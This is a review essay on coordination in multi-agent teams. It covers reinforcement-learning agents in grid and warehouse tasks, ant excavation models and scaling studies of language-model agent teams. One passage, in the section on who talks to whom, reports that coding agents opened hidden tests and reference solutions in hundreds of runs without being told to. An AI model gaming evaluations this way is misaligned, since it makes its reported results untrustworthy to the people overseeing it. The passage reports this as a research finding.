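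With five agents and 100 tasks, independent Q-learning and MAA2C had similar returns (6,106 and 6,090), but independent Q-learning had 0.154 forced idle agents per decision and MAA2C had 0.017. This ninefold difference was one of the largest between methods.

This difference hardly affects the return because conflicts wasted so little time. If a run has about 100 decisions, independent Q-learning lost around 15 agent-steps to conflicts. The run lasted about 490 steps, or 2,460 agent-steps for a team of five, so the loss was about 0.6%. It would matter more if a conflict wasted more than one step, for example if two ambulances drove across a city to the same patient.

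In seven of the nine configurations, multi-agent PPO and independent PPO have identical returns, margins of error, and conflict and idling figures. As a result, 51 of the 276 comparisons either compare these identical results with each other or repeat another comparison, so the 121 similar pairs are not 121 independent pieces of evidence. Two methods trained separately would normally differ at least slightly. With full observability, both critics may have received the same information, which could make the methods equivalent, but that wouldn't explain why they differ in the other two configurations.

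### Penalizing conflicts

The reward in STAT has no term for conflicts, so perhaps the agents had too little reason to avoid them. To test this, Cardei and colleagues retrained three methods with five agents and twelve tasks, and subtracted one point from the team's reward for every agent that lost a conflict. They excluded the penalty from the final return.

| Method | Change in conflict rate | Conflict rate with the penalty |
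|---|---|---|
| FDQN | −22.4% | 0.076 |
| QMIX | −11.7% | 0.124 |
| Independent Q-learning | −3.8% | 0.233 |

The return changed by less than 0.4% for every method. The penalty therefore reduced conflicts without slowing the team down much, but it didn't come close to eliminating them.

Credit assignment probably explains why independent Q-learning improved least, since an agent already walking to its task loses the same point as the two that clashed. The one-point penalty is also small, since an agent already loses a point for each idle step. The researchers tried only this amount, so we don't know whether a larger penalty would have worked better.

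These conflict rates don't seem to be on the same scale as the earlier ones. In the main results for this configuration, FDQN and independent Q-learning both had 0.260 conflicts per decision. Here, independent Q-learning had about two and a half times FDQN's rate even before the penalty. The percentage changes are therefore safer to compare than the rates.

### Checks in foraging and warehouse tasks

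Cardei and colleagues made similar measurements in two established benchmarks, where agents have to do more than choose different tasks. In level-based foraging, each agent and each piece of food has a level. Agents can collect a piece of food only if their combined levels are high enough, so several may need to stand next to it and load it in the same step. This means agents often have to choose the same target, which would be a conflict in STAT.

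With two agents that could see everything, multi-agent PPO and independent Q-learning earned almost the same return, 0.984 and 0.994 out of a possible 1. But 53% of multi-agent PPO's attempts to load food failed, compared with 19% of independent Q-learning's. Independent Q-learning also collected food 16% faster. The results were similar when the agents could see only part of the map.

Independent Q-learning did much worse in the version with three agents. With full observability, its return was only 0.303, compared with 0.984 for multi-agent PPO and 0.992 for independent PPO. The number of joint actions grew only from 36 to 216. The three-agent version also has a larger map and more food, so we can't attribute the drop to the extra agent alone. Oddly, independent Q-learning did better when its three agents saw less of the map, with a return of 0.625.

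A low failure rate doesn't necessarily mean good teamwork. With full observability, QMIX's three agents failed in 21% of their attempts, the lowest rate of any method, but they collected almost no food.

The same thing happened in the warehouse task, where robots carry shelves through shared aisles and can block one another. In the small warehouse with four robots, other robots or obstacles blocked only 0.16% of forward moves under multi-agent PPO, compared with 2.3% under independent PPO. But the multi-agent PPO team averaged only 0.12 deliveries per run, compared with 2.7 for the independent PPO team, so its robots had few occasions to block one another.

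In the smallest warehouse, doubling the number of robots more than doubled average deliveries. Independent PPO averaged 2.7 deliveries with two robots and 18.5 with four, even though the number of joint actions grew from 25 to 625. Results varied widely between training runs, with a margin of error of 12.7 deliveries for the larger team. One possible explanation for the improvement is that rewards are rare in this task, and four robots are more likely than two to make a first delivery by chance and start learning from it.

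## Independent learners in crowded spaces

In the smallest warehouse, a team of four robots delivered more than a team of two, but extra robots eventually start to get in one another's way. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi (2025) trained teams of different sizes on grids of different sizes to find the point where this happens.

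All the agents try to reach the same goal square. At every step, each one moves in one of four directions or stays put. An agent earns 1 when it arrives and loses 0.005 for every step. The grids are 8 to 32 squares on a side, and agents fill between 1/32 and 1/2 of the squares. The table gives the team sizes for these densities.

| Side of grid | 1/32 full | 1/16 full | 1/8 full | 1/4 full | 1/2 full |
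|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| 16 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| 24 | 18 | 36 | 72 | 144 | 288 |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | not tested |

The smallest team has 25 joint actions and the largest has about 2 × 10²⁰¹, but each agent compares only its own five actions. The difficulty therefore comes from learning alongside others and sharing a limited space. Yamaguchi trained each of the 19 combinations for up to 1,500 episodes with each of 50 random seeds.

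### How learning teammates change the environment

A formula shows why an action's results shift as an agent's teammates learn, the problem called non-stationarity. If agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ in state $s$, the probability that the next state is $s'$ is

$$P_i^t(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \ne i} \pi_j^t(a_j \mid s)$$

Here $P$ describes how the environment responds to all the agents' actions, $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of every agent except $i$, and $\pi_j^t(a_j \mid s)$ is the probability that agent $j$ takes action $a_j$ in state $s$ at time $t$ in training. The formula averages over the other agents' possible actions. $P$ stays fixed, but the average changes as the other agents' policies change.

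Suppose a robot tries to enter an empty square, and a second robot tries to enter the same square 20% of the time. If both try, neither gets in, so the first robot's move works 80% of the time. Later in training, the second robot has learned that the square is on its way to the goal and tries to enter it 90% of the time. The first robot's move now works only 10% of the time, although neither the grid nor the first robot's policy has changed.

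With $N$ agents, the sum has $5^{N-1}$ terms, but no agent has to calculate it, because every step the agent takes is a sample from the average. However, these samples go out of date. Yamaguchi's agents learn from a replay buffer, a store of past steps, and the older steps reflect how teammates used to behave.

Independent learners often succeed anyway. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that researchers have seen independent Q-learning converge in cooperative games with shared rewards, even though it violates an assumption of the single-agent convergence proofs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that it often works well when agents are alike, share network weights and receive frequent rewards. Yamaguchi's agents were alike and shared weights, but their only positive reward came on arrival.

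### Three regimes

Yamaguchi used two measures. The cooperative success rate is the share of test episodes in which every agent reaches the goal. The stability index uses the error that Q-learning corrects at each step, which is the difference between the new target and the old estimate. If $v$ is the variance of these errors within an episode, and $v_{\max}$ is the highest variance found in any of the 19 conditions, the index is

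$$S = 1 - \frac{v}{v_{\max}}$$

The condition with the most variable errors scores 0, and one with almost constant errors scores close to 1. Yamaguchi treats a low score as a sign of strong non-stationarity.

On small, sparsely filled grids, both measures were high, and Yamaguchi calls this the coordinated regime. On large or crowded grids, the success rate fell to nearly zero, which is the jammed regime. In the fragile regime between them, the agents' arrival times repeatedly drew closer together and then spread out again during training.

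Sixteen agents on a grid of side 16 were still in the coordinated regime, but 18 agents on a grid of side 24 were in the fragile one, probably because the goal was farther away and harder to find. The number of joint actions and crowding don't explain the difference well, since the second team was only slightly larger and its grid was half as densely filled.

### Is this a phase transition?

Yamaguchi compares the boundaries between these regimes to phase transitions, such as water turning to steam. In *Empirical Hardness in Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Ren, Ewing and colleagues (2025) describe a phase transition as an abrupt change when some quantity passes a critical value. Their example is 3-SAT, a logic puzzle about whether variables can satisfy a list of conditions. Random puzzles are hardest at about 4.25 conditions per variable, where they switch from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable.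 They say nobody has formally studied phase transitions in multi-agent pathfinding, the problem of moving many agents to their destinations without collisions.

The success rate would fall steeply in larger teams even if each agent were as likely to arrive as in a smaller one, because the whole episode fails if one agent doesn't arrive. If each agent arrives 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole team arrives 98% of the time with two agents, 28% with 128, and 8% with 256. In *Advancing Learnable Multi-Agent Pathfinding Solvers with Active Fine-Tuning* (2025), 99.9% of 1,048,576 agents reached their destinations and the run still counted as unsolved. The benchmark in *POGEMA* (2022) therefore measures individual arrivals as well as team success, while Yamaguchi's map uses only team success.

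The rule for ending episodes may also have disadvantaged larger teams. An episode stopped once the team's total reward reached 0.8 per agent, which is 6.4 for eight agents. Seven arrivals bring in 7, so if the step penalties so far total less than 0.6 (fewer than 120 steps across all agents), the episode ends before the eighth agent arrives, and a team could fail because it was fast. Teams of two or four agents can't reach their target until everyone has arrived. Yamaguchi doesn't say whether the test episodes followed this rule. It is also unclear which episodes counted, because the methods describe separate tests without exploration, while the map's caption refers to the last quarter of the training episodes.

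Space also limits how quickly the team can finish. The goal is one square with four neighbours, so if each neighbouring square holds one agent, at most four agents can enter the goal per step. The team of 288 would then need at least 72 of its 192 steps to enter. If the goal admitted only one agent per step, the team could not finish in 192 steps. Yamaguchi doesn't specify which rule applied, but under either one, agents would have to queue even if no learning were involved.

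The three regimes come partly from how Yamaguchi drew the map. The threshold for each measure is its 60th percentile across the 19 conditions, and a condition's distance from the two thresholds is

$$d = \sqrt{(\text{success rate} - \tau_1)^2 + (S - \tau_2)^2}$$

where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the thresholds. Conditions with $d$ below about 0.4 are fragile. Now suppose both measures fell in a perfectly straight line from 1 to 0 as the grids got larger. Both thresholds would be 0.6, and every condition with scores between about 0.32 and 0.88 would count as fragile. The map would show three regimes with two boundaries, although nothing abrupt had happened.

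Training conditions changed with team size too. Every team trained for the same number of episodes, and exploration fell to its minimum of 1% after about 228 episodes. A single agent moving at random needs on the order of 100 steps to find the goal on the smallest grid and 3,000 on the largest, but the time limit per episode rose only from 64 steps to 256. The agents also shared a replay buffer of 100,000 steps. If the buffer stores each agent's steps separately, it holds at least 781 episodes for the team of two but may hold only one and a half for the team of 256. In that case, the larger team learned from more recent experience, but from far fewer episodes.

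It is also doubtful that the stability index measures non-stationarity. A team that never reaches the goal never receives an unexpected reward, so its errors may be small and it may look stable. Yamaguchi's appendix reports more variable errors on the two smaller grids, which should lower their stability scores, but according to the main text, stability falls as grids get larger. The index also stays low in the jammed regime, where the paper reports that non-stationarity weakens.

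The experiments show that this way of training works worse on larger and more crowded grids. To establish a phase transition, researchers would need to test many closely spaced densities and check whether the drop in performance became steeper as the grid grew. They would also need to give larger teams enough training and report how many agents arrived.

### Removing the identifiers

Yamaguchi's "independent" agents all used the same network. Each agent's input included an identifier, a row of zeros with a single 1 in that agent's position, so that the agents could still behave differently. *Graph-Based Inference and Topology-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Railway Network Management* (2026) points out that this row needs one entry per agent, so a network trained for 32 agents can't run a team of 64.

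When Yamaguchi removed the identifiers, the success rate no longer depended on density and the three regimes disappeared. Yamaguchi concludes that small differences between agents produce the non-stationarity that causes the regimes.

This doesn't follow from the formula. Agents without identifiers share one policy, but that policy changes during training, so every agent's teammates still change. If non-stationarity were the main obstacle to coordination, removing it should have helped, but the coordinated regime disappeared along with the other regimes. The test covered only the two smaller grids, with 25 seeds instead of 50.

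Another explanation is that the agents could no longer take different roles. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) describes a game in which two agents earn a reward only if they choose different actions. If they share a network and see the same thing, they have the same probability of choosing each action, so they can't succeed more than half the time. When each agent drew a random number and broadcast it, the agents used the numbers to rank themselves and take different roles, and they succeeded every time. Yamaguchi's agents stood on different squares, so their situations were not identical, but identifiers would have made it easier to decide who should give way.

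In *Decentralized Master-Mind*, Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues (2026) study a similar problem in a narrow corridor. Two agents have to swap ends, and one must step aside into the only side square. When the agents choose independently at random, they fail about half the time, as the two robots in the aisle do. In the paper's method, the agents exchange provisional choices several times before moving. After four rounds, 94.8% of joint actions were valid, and after twelve, 99.9% were.

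The same method works for large teams. In a simulated warehouse of 33 by 46 squares, all 192 agents reached their destinations in every test. On city maps of 64 by 64 squares, all 256 agents arrived in 92% of tests, even though the method had learned from expert plans for at most 32 agents. With a central program that prevented collisions, it also guided more than a million agents through mazes. These agents have the same five moves as Yamaguchi's, but each had its own destination, so the teams avoided a queue for a single square. The results show that large teams can learn to avoid jams, but not which of these differences was responsible.

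### Digging a tunnel

A narrow tunnel leaves robots much less room to avoid one another. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Aina and Ha (2025) trained simulated robots to fetch pellets from the far end of a tunnel and carry them home. The robots could move in four directions or stop. They earned rewards for picking up pellets, delivering them and moving towards their current destination. Robots without a pellet lost points for collisions.

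Their own method, S-MADRL, adds two things to independent Q-learning. The first is a shared virtual map, inspired by the scent trails of ants. Robots leave marks on it showing where they have been and whether they were carrying a pellet, and the marks fade over time. The map also shows how crowded the tunnel is.

The other approach is training in stages, which Aina and Ha use for the larger teams. Two robots learn first, then others join one at a time while the earlier robots' policies stay fixed. This removes the non-stationarity for the newcomer, because the other policies in the formula no longer change. However, each additional robot needs another round of training.

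The table shows the number of pellets delivered per episode. The last column gives the number of joint actions for comparison.

| Robots | Independent Q-learning | Multi-agent PPO | MA-DQN | S-MADRL | Joint actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 43 | 32 | 46 | 5 |
| 2 | 63 | 99 | 15 | 87 | 25 |
| 3 | 99 | 92 | 11 | 102 | 125 |
| 4 | 73 | 57 | 8 | 115 | 625 |
| 5 | 79 | 21 | 1 | 114 | 3,125 |
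| 6 | 43 | 22 | 2 | 105 | 15,625 |
| 8 | 35 | 2 | 0 | 110 | 390,625 |

Aina and Ha attribute the failures of earlier methods partly to the exponential growth of states and actions. That growth may have contributed in the larger teams, but MA-DQN, which they class as a joint-action learner, already did worse with two robots than with one. Two robots have only 25 joint actions, so another problem must have contributed to the worse result.

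S-MADRL prevented the collapse, but it didn't benefit from more than four robots. A team of four delivered about 29 pellets per robot, and a team of eight about 14. Small differences between methods mean little, because the published totals have no margins of error. Even with a single robot, which has no others to coordinate with, results ranged from 32 to 53 across the seven methods.

Aina and Ha observed two successful patterns. In what they call a bucket brigade, robots heading to the pellets keep to one lane and robots carrying pellets keep to the other. S-MADRL and independent learning both often led to this pattern. In the other pattern, which was more common among joint-action learners, two robots work while the rest wait. This keeps the tunnel clear, but the waiting robots crowd the home area as the team grows.

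### When some agents should stay idle

With S-MADRL, three robots shared the work equally, but in teams of four or five, some did much more than others, and some did best by staying idle. In one recorded run with five robots, three fetched pellets while the other two stayed idle, which nobody had programmed them to do.

Fire ants do something similar. In *Emergent Workload Inequality in Collective Excavation*, Treers, Rajanala and colleagues (2026) put groups of 2 to 25 ants in containers with a single narrow entrance to the sand. The number of active diggers grew roughly with the square root of the group size, so a group of 25 had about five. The researchers estimated these numbers from how unequally the ants shared the work, and ran only three or four trials for each group size.

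A simple model shows why extra diggers can reduce output. Suppose the tunnel is $L$ cells long and two cells wide, and $n$ ants are scattered through it at random. Two ants side by side block the way. An ant has to cross $2L$ cells to get in and out, and its trip fails if it meets a blockage. If the ants' positions are redrawn at random at every step, the expected number of successful trips is

$$D = n\left(1 - \frac{n(n-1)}{2L(2L-1)}\right)^{2L}$$

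In a tunnel 24 cells long, two active ants complete 1.9 trips on average, five complete 3.3 and eight complete only 2.4. A group of eight therefore does better if three stay outside. Treers and colleagues use an approximation of this formula to show that the best number of active ants grows only with the square root of the tunnel's length, so the tunnel has to be about four times as long for that number to double.

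But idleness doesn't always help. *Toward Task Capable Active Matter* (2025) found in preliminary experiments with digging robots that unequal workloads improved output in long tunnels but reduced it in short ones.

Atasoy Bingöl, Töpfer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots*, use a more general formula from computing for the output of a team of $n$ robots:

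$$C(n) = \frac{n}{1 + \alpha(n-1) + \beta n(n-1)}$$

Here $\alpha$ measures competition for shared resources, such as space, and $\beta$ measures the overhead of keeping the robots coordinated. If $\beta$ is above zero, output eventually falls as the team grows. For example, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.01$, ten robots do the work of 3.6 robots working without interference, while twenty do the work of only 3.0. The formula doesn't include the number of joint actions.

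Jams can also build up among agents that aren't learning. *From Real-Time Planning to Reliable Execution* (2026) describes a simulation of 300 industrial robots that received 80 new tasks every minute. When the robots settled conflicts by giving way locally, the fleet's output peaked at about 35 tasks per minute. It began to collapse after about 30 hours and was close to zero at 42 hours, because the local moves couldn't clear the accumulated deadlocks. With SCALE, the paper's proposed coordination system, the same fleet mostly completed between 40 and 55 tasks per minute from hour 10 to hour 60.

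## Teams of language-model agents

A language model builds text out of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and picks each one from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. A message of 100 tokens can therefore take 100,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, forms, far more than the about 10⁴² joint actions available to a squad of 27 marines. Two models each writing such a message at the same time have 10¹⁰⁰⁰ joint actions.

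These numbers don't predict how hard it is for the models to work together. Nearly all possible messages are gibberish, which a trained model is extremely unlikely to write. The models also share a great deal of knowledge before they start, and they can tell each other their plans. If two of them controlled the robots in the narrow aisle, a single message ("keep right") would be enough to coordinate them.

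A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action and carries it out. The action may be a message to a teammate or a tool call, such as a web search or a file edit. Researchers studying teams of these agents usually count messages, tokens and errors instead of joint actions. In the tiger problem, free and instant communication turns two agents into a single decision-maker. But each message between language-model agents uses tokens and usually leaves out some of the sender's information.

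A team of $n$ agents has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs that could exchange messages. Two agents form one pair, eight form 28 and sixteen form 120. The number of pairs grows with the square of the team size, not exponentially. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, point out that this is an upper limit on the pairs that communicate, not a count of actual messages. If every agent talks only to a coordinator, the number of communicating pairs grows in proportion to the team size.

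### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. A turn is one round of reasoning and response by one agent.

| Arrangement | How the agents work | Average turns per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 7.2 |
| Independent | Agents work separately, and their answers are joined without any checks | 11.4 |
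| Decentralized | Agents discuss the task with one another in rounds | 26.1 |
| Centralized | A coordinator divides the work and checks the results | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | A coordinator directs the agents, who can also message one another | 44.3 |

They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, with the same tools and instructions in every arrangement. One of the models was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. These are the average success rates for three of the arrangements:

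| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Searching the web | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Working at a command line | 34% | 35% | 28% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's filings and a third considers the effect on its operations. A coordinator then combines what they found. A single agent has to do all this in sequence, and in the runs Kim and colleagues examined, it often didn't search widely enough.

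Crafting an item takes a few steps in a fixed order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. A centralized team gave the recipe to one agent, an inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe takes no time and every agent can already see the inventory, so assigning those two jobs to separate agents only added messages. All four kinds of team did worse than a single agent on this benchmark, and the best, the hybrid team, succeeded 35% of the time.

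Decentralized teams did slightly better than single agents at searching the web (35%) and at office tasks (66%). The results for software and the command line are less certain because each combination of model and arrangement attempted only 20 tasks.

### The cost of extra agents

Kim and colleagues found that the total number of turns $T$ grew faster than the number of agents $n$:

$$T = 2.72\,(n+0.5)^{1.724}$$

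This gives about 24 turns for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten. The teams in the experiments had an average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task. If that budget stayed the same, three agents would have about 200 tokens per turn, but ten would have about 31, roughly one sentence. Kim and colleagues conclude that beyond three or four agents, each one has too few tokens to reason adequately.

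That limit is an inference from the formula. The main experiments had at most four agents, so the figures for six and ten are extrapolations. The number of turns also depends heavily on how the agents are arranged, as three independent agents took 11.4 turns and three decentralized ones took 26.1. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, teams running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. The limit applies only to a fixed token budget, because a team with more tokens could give each agent more.

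The token budgets in the experiments may not have been equal either. Over the first four tasks in the table, single agents and centralized teams had almost the same average success rate, but Kim and colleagues report about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents, so the centralized teams must have used about three times as many tokens in total. The researchers may have matched the tokens used for reasoning but not those used for messages.

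Wu and colleagues measured token use in teams of 1 to 32 agents that built web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. Total token use kept rising with team size. Tokens per agent fell until teams reached around eight agents, then rose. Wu and colleagues call this lowest point the empirical optimum.

However, a team that uses fewer tokens per agent can still use more tokens in total. Suppose an application needs 64,000 tokens of planning whatever the team size, and the other work of $n$ agents takes 1,000 × $n^2$ tokens. One agent uses 65,000 tokens. Eight agents use 128,000, or 16,000 each, and 32 agents use 1,088,000, or 34,000 each. A team of eight uses the fewest tokens per agent, but it uses about twice as many tokens as one agent to build the same application. The extra tokens might produce a better or faster result, but Wu and colleagues don't report how quality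 or speed changed with team size.

### What the fitted model explains

Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 260 combinations to find which properties of a team and its task predict success. The number of agents had no significant effect of its own. Its coefficient was 0.040, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the data fit a small benefit or a small loss about equally well. Team size varied only from one to four, so this is weak evidence about larger teams.

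In Kim and colleagues' model, teams helped less when a single agent was already good at the task. They report that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, and they call this their most robust finding. However, the term that passed their strictest checks was the single-agent success rate by itself, and its positive coefficient mainly shows that teams do well on the same tasks as single agents. Evidence for a ceiling would come from the term that combines the single-agent rate with team size, which became uncertain when they allowed for having only six benchmarks. The rule also has exceptions, such as office tasks, where decentralized teams improved on a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time.

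On combinations held out from the fitting, the model explained 37% of the variation in success. A much simpler version using only the strength of the language model, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little. The full model was better at ranking arrangements, and it picked the best one for 87% of held-out combinations.

One of those detailed measures, error amplification, estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, with a single agent set at 1. It was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralized teams. Kim and colleagues attribute this order to differences in who checks the work. A coordinator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer, but an independent team has nobody to do this.

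Independent teams had an error amplification factor of 17.2, but over the first four tasks they failed only about 1.2 times as often as single agents. It is unclear what the factor measures for these teams, since their members never communicate and the same paper records no coordination failures among them. In the fitted model, error amplification had no significant effect of its own.

### Who keeps talking to whom

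Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded every message and nearly every file read and write in 1,902 runs of programming teams. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one task, each agent knew part of the specification for a single function, and the team had to put the parts together. In the other, the program was a chain of steps, and each agent wrote one or more consecutive steps.

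On the shared-specification task, the average number of messages rose from 6.1 with two agents to 71.3 with eight. Much of this growth came from introductions, since each agent contacted most of its teammates early on. Many pairs exchanged few messages after that. The average number of messages for each sender-recipient pair fell from about three in teams of two to 1.27 in teams of eight.

Destefanis and Aste counted two agents as lasting partners if at least one of them sent two or more messages to the other during the run. The table shows how many lasting partners an agent had on average.

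| Agents | Shared specification | Chain of steps | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.92 | 1.57 | 3 |
| 8 | 5.47 | 2.99 | 7 |
| 16 | not tested | 0.28 (longer chain) | 15 |

They conclude that lasting coordination per agent "barely grows", but these numbers rise sixfold on the shared specification and threefold on the chain as the team grows from two to eight agents. The conclusion fits better if we count only the teammates that an agent itself keeps writing to. In the eight-agent chain, each agent had about two.

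The columns differ because the tasks differ. An agent with part of a shared specification needs something from almost every other agent, while an agent in a chain mainly has to agree on formats with its neighbours, like a machine in a sparse coordination graph. Part of the growth on the shared specification also came from having more agents than parts. The specification had only four parts, so four agents in a team of eight had none, and they sent 62% of the messages because they had to ask the others for everything.

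Agents in teams of sixteen still communicated, despite the drop to 0.28 partners. On a sixteen-step chain, teams of eight and sixteen both sent about 47 messages per run, but messages to a named teammate fell from 34.6 to 12.2, while broadcasts to the whole team rose from 12.3 to 34.0. The partner count leaves out broadcasts, and twelve of the twenty larger teams used nothing else.

Broadcasting saves the sender effort, but every teammate still receives the message. If we count each broadcast once per recipient, the eight-agent teams had about 35 + 12.3 × 7 = 121 deliveries per run and the sixteen-agent teams had about 12 + 34 × 15 = 522. Destefanis and Aste's conclusion that the messaging overhead of growth "falls to zero" therefore holds only for messages sent.

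Agents can also reach many others at once through shared files. Destefanis and Aste required eight-agent teams to coordinate this way. The teams produced 42% fewer tokens on the shared specification but 10% more on the chain, where agents were already passing their work along in files. With sixteen agents on the long chain, this requirement raised token use from 333,000 to 578,000 per run, and every team succeeded with or without it.

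Telling one agent that it was the coordinator had no reliable effect on success, and messages didn't become concentrated on that agent. Assigning the role this way is a much weaker change than Kim and colleagues' centralized arrangement, where all communication goes through the coordinator.

There are two reasons for caution about the figures. When Destefanis and Aste repeated the shared-specification runs with identical instructions, messages grew as team size to the power 1.76 in one set and 2.44 in the other, though the two sets on the chain agreed closely, at 1.92 and 1.93. The agents also looked for the answers, opening the hidden tests in 234 runs and the reference solution in 77, although nobody had told them to. The results for coordinators and shared files held up in 244 further runs with decoys in place of the tests and solution, but those runs all had eight agents, so they didn't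 retest the effect of team size.

### Hundreds of agents

Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, studied much larger teams, with 8 to 512 agents. They traced how one agent's statement led others to revise it, contradict it or hand out further work, and called everything that followed from one statement a cascade. The chance that a cascade had $x$ steps was roughly proportional to

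$$x^{-2.22}\,e^{-x/c}$$

where $c$ is a size beyond which cascades become very rare. This is a power law with a cut-off. Below the cut-off, a cascade ten times as large is about 166 times as rare. Most statements therefore led to very little, while a few set off hundreds of steps.

The largest cascades grew roughly as team size to the power 0.85, so going from 8 to 512 agents made them about 34 times as large. We should expect much of this growth even if the agents in larger teams behaved the same way, because a larger team starts more cascades and so has more chances to produce a huge one. Venkatesh and Cui calculate that this alone would give an exponent of about 0.82. They also gave larger teams more work, so their results don't separate the effect of team size from that of workload.

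The largest number of statements that agents merged in one step grew more slowly, as team size to the power 0.42, or about sixfold over the same range. Activity also became more concentrated, and in the largest teams the most active tenth of the participating agents did about a third of the work. Venkatesh and Cui suggest that agents keep returning to statements that already have a lot of attention.

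When activity was most intense, 68% of runs failed. These failed runs had more contradictions and fewer merges than successful runs. Harder problems could cause both the contradictions and the failures. But Venkatesh and Cui report that success improved when they prompted agents to merge their results whenever too many lines of work were open, which suggests that poor merging was at least part of the cause.

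### When the parts don't fit together

Every eight-agent team failed one of Destefanis and Aste's tasks, a chain of eight steps for calculating invoices, because of a small disagreement about rounding. Teams of two and four agents succeeded in nine runs out of ten. In those teams, one agent wrote both the step that calculated tax and the step that formatted the invoice. In the eight-agent teams, different agents wrote these two steps. One had instructions to pass on the tax unrounded, and the other to round everything at the end. The agents discussed rounding in all ten runs but never agreed on a rule.

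The failure came from where the work was divided. Team size alone doesn't explain it, because all the sixteen-agent teams completed a longer chain. The eight-agent teams also sent more messages than the four-agent teams, but this didn't help.

Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in pairs of coding agents. Their benchmark, *CooperBench*, has 652 tasks, each with two features to add to the same software. The features are compatible but usually affect overlapping code. Each agent adds one feature in its own copy of the software, and the two can exchange messages but can't see each other's changes. A program then merges their work and tests both features.

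Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that added both features. Each agent could take up to 100 actions, and raising that limit didn't improve results, so the limit doesn't explain the gap. The single agent had the advantage of seeing both features and all of its own changes.

Messages reduced conflicts between the agents' changes but didn't significantly improve success. The agents often agreed on which lines each would edit without agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, they kept their edits apart but never discussed the values that both parts needed to use. Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failures by hand and attributed 42% to an agent that knew its partner's plan but worked as if the partner weren't carrying it out. Another 32% came from broken or uncheckable promises, and 26% from poor communication,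 such as unanswered questions.

Planning early was more useful than talking a lot. Conflicts occurred in 29% of runs when an agent sent a plan in its first turn, and in 51% of runs otherwise. This is a correlation, so easier tasks or better runs may account for part of the difference.

In a small test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Khatua and colleagues don't specify whether each new agent also brought a new feature. If it did, some decline would be inevitable because every feature has to work. If each feature worked independently with a probability of about 0.83, which matches the 68.6% for two agents, three features would all work 57% of the time and four 47%. The measured rates are lower, so the extra agents probably also made it harder to fit the parts together.

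### One agent for each user

Agents often share resources without sharing a goal. Several people may each send an agent to book appointments at the same clinic or use the same computing budget. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. It measured the result for the whole group, although each separate agent initially knew only its own user's request.

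In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers had jobs to run overnight but too few tokens to run them all. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate agents that could exchange messages achieved 30%, and those that couldn't achieved 7%. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%. The stronger model did better in every arrangement, but its separate agents still achieved less than half as much as its coordinator.

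The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. The jobs also differed between team sizes, so team size may not be the only reason. Adding an agent that only directed the others improved results at every size. When this agent's instructions included ranking jobs by value, the teams with four and eight users did better than the single coordinator.

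In another environment, agents handled group orders and bookings in which one user made a special request, such as wanting only a side dish. Someone almost always sent the request to the agent that completed the order, but that agent had received it by the time it placed the order in only 47–67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with Opus 5 and blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages. The teams then honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% when the researchers reran the same cases without the block.

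In the clinic, 17 to 52 agents each tried to get an urgent patient into a full calendar. Opus 5 teams succeeded 70.5% of the time and the coordinator 84.3%. Clearer instructions, such as never sending an urgent patient elsewhere instead of booking a visit, raised the teams' rate to 95.3%. This gain shows that much of the teams' shortfall came from how agents handled requests, but the higher rate isn't fairly comparable with the coordinator's, which appears to come from runs without those instructions. Opus 5 teams also did better when their agents couldn't message one another directly and relied on shared patient notes and the calendar.

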